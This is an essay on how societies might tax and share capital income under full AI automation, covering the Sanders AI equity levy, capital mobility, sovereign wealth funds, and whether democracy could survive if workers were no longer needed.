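A voter poll gives a rough idea of how people might vote if incomes fell. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that about half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported the tax, compared with roughly four in ten of those with more. If every Californian had voted like the poorer group, the result would have been close to a tie rather than a large majority for the tax. This probably understates the effect of mass unemployment, because losing a salary for good is a much bigger change than earning less than $100,000. Age divided voters more sharply than income did. Most of those under 30 voted yes, while about seven in ten of those 65 and over voted no. These older voters resemble Meltzer and Richard's pensioner with property, although very few pensioners would have owed the tax.

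Californians were more willing to tax income. They passed Proposition 3, which makes permanent a tax on incomes above $371,000 that voters first approved in 2012 (Jones, 2026, *Schools to get billions in funding with passage of Prop. 3*). Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted a graduated income tax with a rate of 8.4 percent above the same amount. These votes show that majorities will tax the rich when they trust how the money will be spent. They are less reassuring about full automation, because the largest fortunes grow mainly through rising share prices, and an income tax generally misses those gains until the owner sells. If nearly all income came from capital, asset taxes, which Californians rejected, would matter much more than income taxes.

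California's legislators cannot override Proposition 42, but voters can repeal it with another ballot measure, and the union behind Proposition 40 has talked of trying again in 2028. Proposition 42 also does not restrict Congress, which could tax billionaires whichever state they moved to.

### Half the stock of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill goes much further. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, issued by his office on 18 June 2026, describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would manage the shares and use the shares' voting rights to block decisions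 that hurt the public.

The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could at first pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. This would supplement wages but could not replace them. To pay $20,000 a year on the same terms, the fund would need to be almost twenty times as large. That could happen if AI companies came to produce most of the national income, which is the case that matters here.

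The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69 percent of 1,690 US adults surveyed by the polling firm Verasight in June 2026 supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Sampling error is only about two points, but wording can matter far more, and The Next Web notes that redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than in its details. Support could also fall during a campaign, as it did for California's Proposition 40, but the same six-point drop would still leave 63 percent in favour. Americans cannot pass a federal law by referendum, however, so the bill needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and The Next Web does not expect this Congress to pass it.

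The White House has shown interest in some form of public stake in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump said the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public a partner in the AI revolution. Earlier that day David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately proposed a government stake before Sanders announced his bill.

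The idea has support from a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of a leading AI company, but they may not want the same thing. A stake that a company offers in return for government favour is very different from a compulsory levy. Government ownership helps people without wages only if the government passes the returns on to them.

### Tax or expropriation?

Sanders calls his levy a tax and critics call it a seizure. Both descriptions fit a general rule that takes shares without payment. Financially, the levy resembles existing taxes. If a company doubles its number of shares and gives the new ones to the fund, someone who owned 10 percent of the company now owns 5 percent. A permanent 50 percent tax on dividends would cost that person about as much. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, and few people call that confiscation. But a dividend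 tax would leave the owner's votes intact, while the levy would give a government commission half the votes in every company it covered. The levy also singles out a handful of firms, which weakens the claim that it is a general rule.

In US courts, much would depend on whether the levy counted as a tax or a taking. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a valid tax. If the courts treated the levy as a taking, the public would have to buy the shares at roughly their market value of $7 trillion. It would then own the stock but owe about as much as the stock was worth, so hardly any wealth would be redistributed.

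Requiring payment in shares makes the tax more vulnerable to a legal challenge as a taking of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in stock.

The levy would face another obstacle even if the courts accepted that it was a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population, which in practice prohibits a tax on wealth. Suppose two states have equal populations, but residents of one own $9 trillion of AI stock and residents of the other own $1 trillion. An apportioned levy of $5 trillion would have to raise $2.5 trillion from each, more than all the AI stock in the second state. The Sixteenth Amendment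 exempts income taxes from this rule, but a levy on stock is not obviously an income tax. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax holdings or unrealized gains without apportionment, and four justices wrote that gains must be realized first.

Supporters could argue that the levy is instead an excise (a tax on an activity), which only has to be uniform across the country. The Court accepted that argument for a tax on corporations measured by their income in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). Nobody has tested it on a levy that takes half of a company's stock, and the present Court seems unlikely to be receptive.

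A determined majority could amend the Constitution, as one did to allow a federal income tax. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment reversed that decision 18 years later, in 1913. Amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block one. If the owners' capital grew by 20 percent a year over a similar wait, it would become about 27 times as large.

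## Could a surviving democracy tax mobile capital and make the transfers last?

Even if a majority passes a heavy tax on capital and the courts uphold it, owners can escape it by putting their machines in another country. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax dividends and capital gains more lightly than wages. Few people will leave their home and friends to save tax, but most investors care much less about where their factories are.

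### Why capital would move faster

A factory cannot cross a border, but its owner can let it wear out and build the next one elsewhere. The speed of this shift depends on the amount of new investment relative to the existing stock. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. Suppose the investor has $100 million in each and now puts all profits into the low-tax country. At a 5 percent return, first-year profits are $10 million, and the low-tax country needs more than eight years to reach $200 million, twice what the other has. At a 100 percent return, first-year profits are $200 million, so the low-tax country ends that year with $300 million, three times as much as the other.

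Faster wear adds to the effect. Economists used to assume that equipment loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30 percent for the chips that run AI. If owners stop replacing equipment that loses 30 percent a year, half its value is gone in two years.

Full automation would also remove one reason to keep capital in a particular country, which is that factories need skilled workers nearby. Robots could run a factory in an empty desert, and perhaps on the high seas or in space, where no country has jurisdiction. Energy and minerals would still tie some machines to particular places, but Trammell and Patel don't expect natural resources to become a serious constraint for a long time.

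Moving a machine avoids only taxes on the machine itself, though. A government can also tax its residents on everything they own worldwide, and then an owner has to hide the wealth or move away. Google's founders, for example, began to leave California. Hiding wealth has become harder. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and even Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. A country is therefore in a better position if its own residents own the robots than if foreigners do.

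### What to tax

Most governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of output when capital's share is one third, but 9.5 percent when that share is 90 percent and 1 percent when it is 99 percent. US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP in total, so the government would need to tax other things.

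| Tax base | What the tax discourages | How owners can avoid it | How much it could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital** | Saving and investing | Build abroad, emigrate, understate values | A large share of output, if owners cannot escape |
| **Capital income** | Saving and investing | Shift profits abroad, delay selling assets | About as much as a tax on capital |
| **Consumption** | Very little, if the rate never changes | Spend abroad, buy untaxed goods, wait for a lower rate | At most what owners would have spent on themselves |
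| **Inheritance** | Saving for heirs | Trusts, foundations, very long lives | Large sums, but once a generation |
| **Land and natural resources** | Almost nothing | Pass off land value as the value of buildings | About 5 percent of income |

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption for as long as people do most of the consuming, because a constant consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving. If someone has $100 that would earn 20 percent over a year and the tax doubles all prices, the money buys $50 worth of goods now or $60 worth next year, so waiting still pays 20 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that reward to 10 percent. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a one-time levy on existing wealth plus a tax on wages. A rate of about 37.5 percent would replace all current US taxes.

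But a consumption tax reaches only what owners spend. Suppose they receive all of output, spend 2 percent of it and reinvest the rest. If the tax doubles prices and the state pays out the revenue, owners and everyone else each get goods worth 1 percent of output. Even an enormous rate could not give everyone else more than 2 percent. In a vastly larger economy that could still be plenty, so the limit matters less to voters who want a comfortable income than to those who want to stop a few families from owning everything. Trammell and Patel also warn that owners who expect a later government to lower the tax would postpone their spending.

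**Capital and capital income.** At a return of 20 percent, a 5 percent tax on capital takes as much as a 25 percent tax on the income from it. The income tax takes the same share of any return, but the tax on capital takes all of a 5 percent return and only a tenth of a 50 percent return. Taxing unusually high profits discourages less investment, because an investor who needs 10 percent and expects 50 will still invest after losing most of the difference. Korinek and Lockwood expect such profits to matter more if a few companies dominate AI, though they are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for taking a risk.

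They consider taxing capital in general only for a later stage, when AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. They compare the problem to harvesting a tree that is still growing. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. It rises to about 11 percent if people are less willing to wait and capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year. But their model has only one country, so nobody can move capital abroad.

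The economist Matthew Weinzierl, in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), finds capital taxes less radical than this because most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks they tax capital partly so that the public sees the economic system as legitimate, and that this reason would grow stronger if AI made its owners vastly richer. Slower growth from these taxes would also matter less amid abundance.

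**Inheritance.** Most people care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing money people expect to spend. They suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant for every newborn. The weakness is that the tax is collected only when owners die, so it would raise nothing if they stopped dying. Even if they do die, a fortune that grows by 20 percent a year becomes 237 times as large in 30 years, and is still 142 times as large after a 40 percent inheritance tax.

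**Land and natural resources.** Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But the tax can never raise more than the rent, because nobody would want to own a field that rents for $100 a year and is taxed $110. Natural resources earn no more than about 5 percent of income. Including urban land would raise that figure today, but by less once being near other people loses its value. Korinek and Lockwood also count radio frequencies, satellite orbits and irreplaceable datasets among the things owners cannot reproduce. Five percent of income could pay for a generous basic income, but it would do little to stop the owners of the other 95 percent from pulling further ahead, unless land and energy eventually became the scarce inputs and earned much more.

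### Robots or software?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many of these taxes in a single model. In the model, production needs machines, including robots and chips, and instructions for them to carry out. People or AI software can supply the instructions. As long as people must supply some of them, wages keep a lasting share of income. Once AI can supply all of them, instructions become plentiful and machines become the scarce input. The machines' share of income then approaches 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software approach zero.

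A tax on robots and chips that pays for a basic income therefore keeps working in this model, although ownership stays as unequal as before. Universal basic capital, which gives every citizen income-earning assets, makes both income and ownership more equal. Taxes on consumption, land and energy help less. A tax on tokens, the units in which AI companies meter their services, might help at first but would eventually tax almost nothing. Selling permits to build robots and chips would work much like a capital tax and might be harder to evade, because the owner pays before they are built.

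Growiec and colleagues also show why the details of a basic income matter. Suppose it starts at $20,000 when average income is $100,000. If the economy then grows by 20 percent a year and the payment stays fixed, after ten years it is worth about 3 percent of average income. The payment has to rise with capital income, but capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a slower increase.

The model shows the direction of effects but not their size, because it does not specify how owners would change their saving or where they would move their capital. Its conclusion about software taxes also depends on AI software becoming cheap. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that it stays expensive and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It simulates a country like Britain that uses AI from a foreign company. The company charges far more than its costs and takes the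 difference out of the country as a licence fee worth about 13 percent of Britain's output.

| Policy in Wossnig's simulation | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the fee | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI sales | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing, because British firms deduct the licence fee as a cost. The robot tax is easy to collect but doesn't tax the fee, where the large profits are. A wealth tax on residents misses those profits too, because the owners live abroad, but it can reach them in a country like the United States, where the owners are residents.

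The foreign ownership figures are probably too high, because foreigners in this version of the simulation can spend their profits only on British assets. Wossnig also chose the size of the licence fee instead of estimating it. So the disagreement is about how much competition AI companies will face. If many companies sell equally good AI, its price will fall towards its cost and the income will go to the owners of robots and chips. If one or two companies can keep charging a large markup, a government that taxes only machines will miss much of the income. A government that doesn't know which will happen could tax both machines and purchases of AI services.

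### Tax competition and the runaway haven

Governments that compete for capital push each other's tax rates down. Suppose two countries each have $100 billion of capital that earns 20 percent a year, and each taxes that income at 50 percent, collecting $10 billion. If one cuts its rate to 30 percent and attracts all the capital, it collects $12 billion and the other collects nothing. If the other then matches the cut and gets its capital back, each collects $6 billion. An agreement to keep the 50 percent rate would leave both better off, but each would be tempted to break it.

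Large countries can easily punish tax havens today because the havens are small. A haven can register companies from around the world, but it has too few workers to host much of the world's production. Robots would remove that limit. If a haven with 1 percent of the world's capital attracted all new investment, it would hold half of the world's capital after about 14 years at a 5 percent return, or after one year at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel fear that such a country could outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

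Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives reasons for doubt. A country that produces less than half of world output could not outgrow the others if they kept trading among themselves, and they could probably copy its technology. No country can make advanced chips alone, so the others could refuse to sell them to the haven. But Forethought considers a country that funds its growth from its own output, whereas a haven would use capital from everywhere else and could pass half of world output much sooner. The other countries would have to impose sanctions before the haven had its own chip factories.

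The owners would also risk the haven's government seizing what they had built there. Trammell and Patel have some hope, which they call "tenuous", that AI could detect cheating on a tax treaty and make threats of punishment believable.

### Who would control the capital?

People without wages would need money every year for the rest of their lives, so collecting the tax once would not be enough. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main redistribution schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that funds it.

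**Philanthropy** would give recipients no guarantee of continued support. Robot owners might maintain a custom in which each must donate to stay on good terms with the others, but if that custom broke down, the donations could end without any government action. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

A universal basic income gives citizens control only through their votes. A legislature could end it in a single budget, and the revenue could disappear if the taxed companies moved abroad. Trammell and Ho answer that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. This is real evidence that such transfers can last, but the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, while few robot owners would expect to live on a basic income.

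**A sovereign wealth fund** holds shares for the state and spends or pays out the returns, as the fund in Sanders's bill would. It receives dividends even if the companies move, so capital mobility is much less of a problem. A later government could still redirect the money, as happened in Alaska.

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue. By mid-2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion, and its transfers provided about two thirds of the money the state can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports the governor's announcement that nearly 600,000 residents were each due a $1,000 dividend in October 2026, plus $200 towards energy costs. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that $4.0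 billion left the fund's earnings account for that year's dividend and state budget. The dividend cost about $600 million, so about 85 percent of the withdrawal went to the government. If the full $4.0 billion had been paid out as dividends, each recipient would have received about $6,700.

Alaska law contains a formula for the dividend, but legislators decide each year how much to pay. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula does not bind the state's budget. By September 2026 a petition for the full dividend had 37,858 signatures, according to *Spann sues state, governor and PFD director in Anchorage court* (Alaska News, 2026). In a November 2026 column, *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts poorer families most.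 A loss of $1,000 is 5 percent of a $20,000 household income but only 0.5 percent of a $200,000 one.

The fund is safer than the dividend because Alaska's constitution forbids the state to spend the principal. But legislators can let inflation erode the principal. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that for the second year in a row the state made no transfer to protect it from inflation. At 3 percent inflation, a sum fixed in dollars would lose about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

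Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, pays no dividend. At the end of 2024 its fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or more than $300,000 per resident, all of it invested abroad. A 2001 guideline allows the government to spend the fund's expected return in an average year. Politicians lowered that figure from 4 to 3 percent of the fund in 2017, and 3 percent now comes to about $9,000 per resident. The money goes into the ordinary budget for services such as hospitals and schools, so Trammell and Ho consider Norway's system closer to free public services than to a basic income. The guideline is not a law, so a majority in parliament could drop it. It has lasted because the parties have kept agreeing to it, during a period when most Norwegians have had wages to live on.

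**Universal basic capital** would give citizens shares in their own names, with dividends and voting rights that do not pass through the state. To cancel it, a government would have to take property from every voter at once, which is harder than trimming a budget. But the government could take back much of the money more quietly by raising the tax on dividends.

The difficult choice is whether people may sell their shares. If sales are allowed, some people will sell and end up with nothing, and Growiec and colleagues expect ownership to become concentrated again. If sales are banned, the holding is only as secure as the law that defines it and will feel to its owner much like a basic income. Trammell and Ho also consider paying people cash and letting them buy shares. They see a case for handing out shares if people would save too little, or if concentrated ownership endangers everyone else.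 A large public fund might also get better investments than millions of small savers.

**Capital with a kill switch** goes furthest. Each citizen would own particular machines and could shut them down or even destroy them, much as workers can now go on strike. To cancel this, a government would have to disable the switches as well as repeal a law. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound "cartoonish" and that building destruction devices into vital infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly. Owners would also have to act together, because in a country of a million owners, one who acted alone would lose their own income and cut national output by only a millionth. A hostile government could also wait while new machines were built without switches. If the stock of machines doubled every year, half of them would be beyond the citizens' control within a year.

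## Would democracy survive if the economy no longer needed workers?

Taxes, dividends and public funds can support people without wages only while those people keep some power over the state. Whether they would keep it depends partly on why the rich accepted democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite in nineteenth-century Western countries gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. If they are right, a technology that made revolution hopeless would remove one of the reasons democracy exists.

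### Why promises were not enough

In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) model a country in which a rich elite rules and the poor majority can threaten revolt only at certain times, such as recessions, when people have less income to lose to turmoil. A revolt destroys part of that year's income, but the poor permanently gain a share of the country's assets and the rich lose everything. In a normal year, a revolt would cost the poor too much, so the rich pay them nothing. In a recession, the rich would pay to prevent a revolt, but everybody knows the payments will stop when the recession ends.

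Suppose a revolt would be worth 150 to the poor, the rich can pay them at most 30 a year, and a revolt is possible in two years out of ten. The rich will pay only in those two years, so the poor can expect 60 and would do better to revolt. If the poor have the vote, they can tax the rich in all ten years and collect 300. Extending the vote is a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it later would be impossible for those who made it or do them too much harm. The rich cannot take the vote back without a coup.

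Frequent unrest can delay democracy. If a revolt were possible in six years out of ten, the rich would have to pay 180 over the decade anyway, so the poor would have no need to revolt. If a revolt were never possible, the rich would not have to offer money or votes. Advanced automation might put them in that position.

European history gives the theory some support. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 and never reversed any of these extensions. Democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Rulers there may have acted because they had seen the danger of revolution in neighbouring countries.

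One objection is that extending the vote could not have led to much redistribution at the time. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that states could not yet tax the rich on a large scale. It also cites a suggestion by the economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson that a ruling elite may choose not to build a tax system that the rest of society could later use against it. The objection weakens the theory more as an account of the nineteenth century than as a guide to the present, because rich countries already have working tax offices. But the owners of AI companies might have the same reason to oppose a national register of wealth or an agency able to value private firms.

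### When a coup pays

Citizens of an existing democracy already have the vote, so what matters to them is whether anyone would take it away. In the 2001 model, the rich stage a coup when the taxes they would escape are worth more than the coup would cost them. With simplified symbols, the condition is:

β(W_E − W_D) + T > (1 − φ)y

W_E is what the rich can expect from next year on if they rule, and W_D is what they can expect if democracy continues. β is the discount factor applied to later income. T is the tax they escape this year, y is their income this year, and φ is the share of it that survives the turmoil.

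Suppose democracy costs the rich 30 a year, and they expect to rule for ten years after a coup before a revolt forces them to restore the vote. If they value future money as highly as present money, the coup saves them 300. If they earn 1,000 a year and the turmoil would destroy 40 percent of one year's income, the coup costs them 400, so they put up with democracy. If the turmoil would destroy only 20 percent, the coup costs them 200, and they come out 100 ahead by staging it.

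Voters who see a coup coming can try to buy the rich off. If a coup costs the rich 200, suspending the tax for a year is not enough, because they still expect to pay 30 in each of the other nine years, or 270 in total, which is more than the coup would cost. A lasting cut to 20 a year would remove the temptation, but the rich have no reason to believe that voters will keep it once the danger has passed. This is the same problem as in the first half of the theory, except that the poor, rather than the rich, are now unable to make a believable promise.

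A constitutional limit on taxes might prevent a coup by the rich. In the model, the poor can gain from such a limit because a coup would leave them with nothing. By this logic, California's new ban on state taxes on financial assets could make democracy slightly safer by making it less threatening to billionaires. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the limit reassures the rich only if they expect it to last, and majorities can amend constitutions.

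They built the theory partly to explain why democracy lasted in northern Europe and kept failing in Latin America. In Argentina, all men could vote from 1912, and coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Greater inequality makes a coup more attractive to the rich because voters want higher taxes. A very unequal country may therefore redistribute less in the long run than a moderately unequal one, because its democracies don't survive. This complicates the median-voter prediction for an automated economy. With an income Gini of 0.95, voters would have a strong reason to tax the owners, who would have an equally strong reason to end democracy.

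The model also implies that when a tax does little economic damage, voters choose a higher rate, which makes a coup more tempting. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to countries that depend on natural resources. It would also apply, at least in part, to full automation, because taxes could no longer discourage anyone from working.

The model treats the rich as a single actor and assumes that a coup succeeds whenever enough of them take part. Real shareholders disagree, and they would need armed people or machines to obey them. So the condition helps identify what would make a coup more or less tempting, but it is less useful for estimating how likely one is.

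### What automation does to the sum

In the model, growth alone doesn't change whether a coup is worthwhile. If all incomes double, both the taxes a coup would save and the income it would destroy double. Automation could change whether a coup is worthwhile because it affects how much income the turmoil destroys and how long the new rulers can stay in power.

Workers can make a coup costly by going on strike. In March 1920, right-wing officers and their allies seized Berlin and declared a new German government. A general strike of about 12 million workers shut down the country, and the coup collapsed within days. If robots did the work, factories and power stations would keep running during a coup unless its opponents controlled the robots. The share of income lost to turmoil might then fall from 40 percent to 20 percent or much less.

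Machines could also replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. That would make it easier to take power and harder for anyone to take it back. In the example, the rich expected to rule for ten years before a revolt ended their rule. The longer they expect to last, the more a coup is worth:

| Expected years in power | Taxes escaped at 30 a year | Does a coup pay if it costs 400? | Does it pay if it costs 200? |
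|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | No | No |
| 10 | 300 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 1,200 | Yes | Yes |

Even at the higher cost, a coup is worthwhile for the rich if they expect to rule for 14 years or more. If the public lost the power to revolt, the rich would have more to gain from a coup because they could expect to keep power, but this loss alone would not end an existing democracy.

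Governments would also stop depending on taxes on wages. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue. A government that relies on these taxes loses money when its people are too sick, badly educated or angry to work.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks democracy could collapse if the elite no longer depended on workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) observes that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and so had obligations to them. The owner of an automated estate would need nobody. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays corporate, payroll and income taxes, plus consumption tax when it spends the profit. If the family converts the factory to make robots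 that farm its land and run its household, it no longer sells anything, and all of those taxes disappear. He concludes that the elite would have no incentive to provide a basic income, public schools or healthcare. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with catastrophic consequences.

Carvalho infers too quickly from the elite's incentives what everyone else would receive. In a working democracy, owners don't need a reason to support a basic income, because voters can impose one. A state could also tax the family's robots and land whether or not the family sold anything. He is more convincing that owners would lose very little by ending democracy if they had the chance, since they would no longer need the goodwill of the people they excluded.

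The years before full automation could be dangerous in a different way. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. If AI put a third of the workforce out of work before machines could police the streets, many people would have little to lose from a revolt and could still carry one out. The owners of booming AI companies would have much to lose, and according to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the rich are most willing to make lasting concessions under these conditions. This opportunity for concessions would end once machines could put down any revolt.

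### Losing influence without a coup

The elite might gain power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence gradually even if nobody planned it and no AI system sought power.

In their account, people influence a state by voting and protesting, and also because the state needs them to do its work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. They think the second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its people. States built schools when they needed skilled workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated armies. Even collecting taxes depends on most people paying without being forced. If AI systems could replace people in all these roles, a government would no longer become poorer or weaker by neglecting its citizens.

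The process could start in companies. A firm that insists on human managers falls behind a competitor whose AI makes decisions faster and at lower cost. Firms that replace people earn more, and they spend some of the money lobbying for rules that make replacement easier. Governments hand over work to AI to keep up with other governments. Voters could use the state to protect their place in the economy, but by then the companies would have more influence over the state and over what voters read and watch.

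Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, even though total output keeps growing.

Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would prevent much of this. If transfers gave ordinary people 30 percent of all income, companies would compete to make what those people wanted. That is a good answer to the claim that the economy would stop serving human customers, but it depends on the transfers continuing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would continue, because a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

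*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who are losing their jobs and influence might interrupt it. American dockworkers, for instance, went on strike and won protection against fully automated equipment. Such resistance could delay the process, or stop it if it spread widely. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put whoever resists at a disadvantage, so a single port or country that held out might only lose business to others.

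### What oil states show

The claim about states and taxes has a precedent in rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so need little work or tax from their citizens. If such states tend to be dictatorships, a state funded by AI might become one too.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and the large number of oil exporters in the Middle East. He estimated that depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's democracy score by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. He also found signs of several causes, including low taxes, generous public spending and well-funded security forces.

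Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, such as a long history of weak government. So they followed each of 168 countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. Countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became slightly more democratic.

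Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect is hard to see when older data are included. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the oil. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that after about 1980, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the state collects the profit.

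In their reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Goldstein and Salib also stress ownership. The economist Hazem Beblawi helped develop the idea of the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from abroad that only a small part of the population helps to collect. In the typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. A state that taxed privately owned AI would instead depend on its own citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib add that Norway's government remains responsive to voters even though its large oil industry is mostly state-controlled.

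Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that resource income need not destroy an existing democracy. The evidence on oil is mostly about dictatorships that survive, and much less about democracies that fall. Like Norway, the United States and Britain would already be democracies when the new income arrived, in their case from automation. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes on their wages, and no country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when hardly anyone does.

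In one respect, the Gulf states come closer to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' labor. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, while citizens receive public jobs, subsidies and free services. These citizens live well with little say in government, so a rentier state can be generous, at least to its own citizens. Fear of revolt may be part of the reason. When revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. This looks much like the temporary payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to make them.

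Goldstein and Salib's distinction also suggests a danger in sharing the wealth through public ownership. A state that owns half of the AI companies through a public fund needs its taxpayers less than a state that taxes private owners does. If it sold AI services to the rest of the world, it would closely fit Beblawi's description of a rentier state. A sovereign wealth fund protects public revenue from owners who move abroad, but it gives whoever controls the government an independent income. Paying dividends straight to citizens would reduce that danger, provided the government could not easily stop the payments.

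### Can machines suppress protest?

The best evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, combined records of about 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because officials buy it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the effect of good weather, which makes protests more likely and which officials cannot control. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology, which suggests that the purchases suppressed protest. Carvalho cites a second study by the same economists, which found that China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies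 and weak democracies.

The study supports one part of the argument about automation, namely that AI can make protest less effective. But China was already a dictatorship with a large police force, so the study does not show that surveillance turns democracies into dictatorships. The cameras helped find people but did not replace the human officers, who could still have refused their orders. Systems that could find, arrest and fight people without human help would be a much larger change than anything in these data.

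### Why rich democracies have lasted

The strongest evidence on the other side is that rich democracies have hardly ever collapsed. Adam Przeworski and three colleagues studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). They measured income per person in 1985 dollars and calculated how long a democracy could expect to last at each level:

| Annual income per person | Expected life of a democracy |
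|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | About 8 years |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 16 years |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 33 years |
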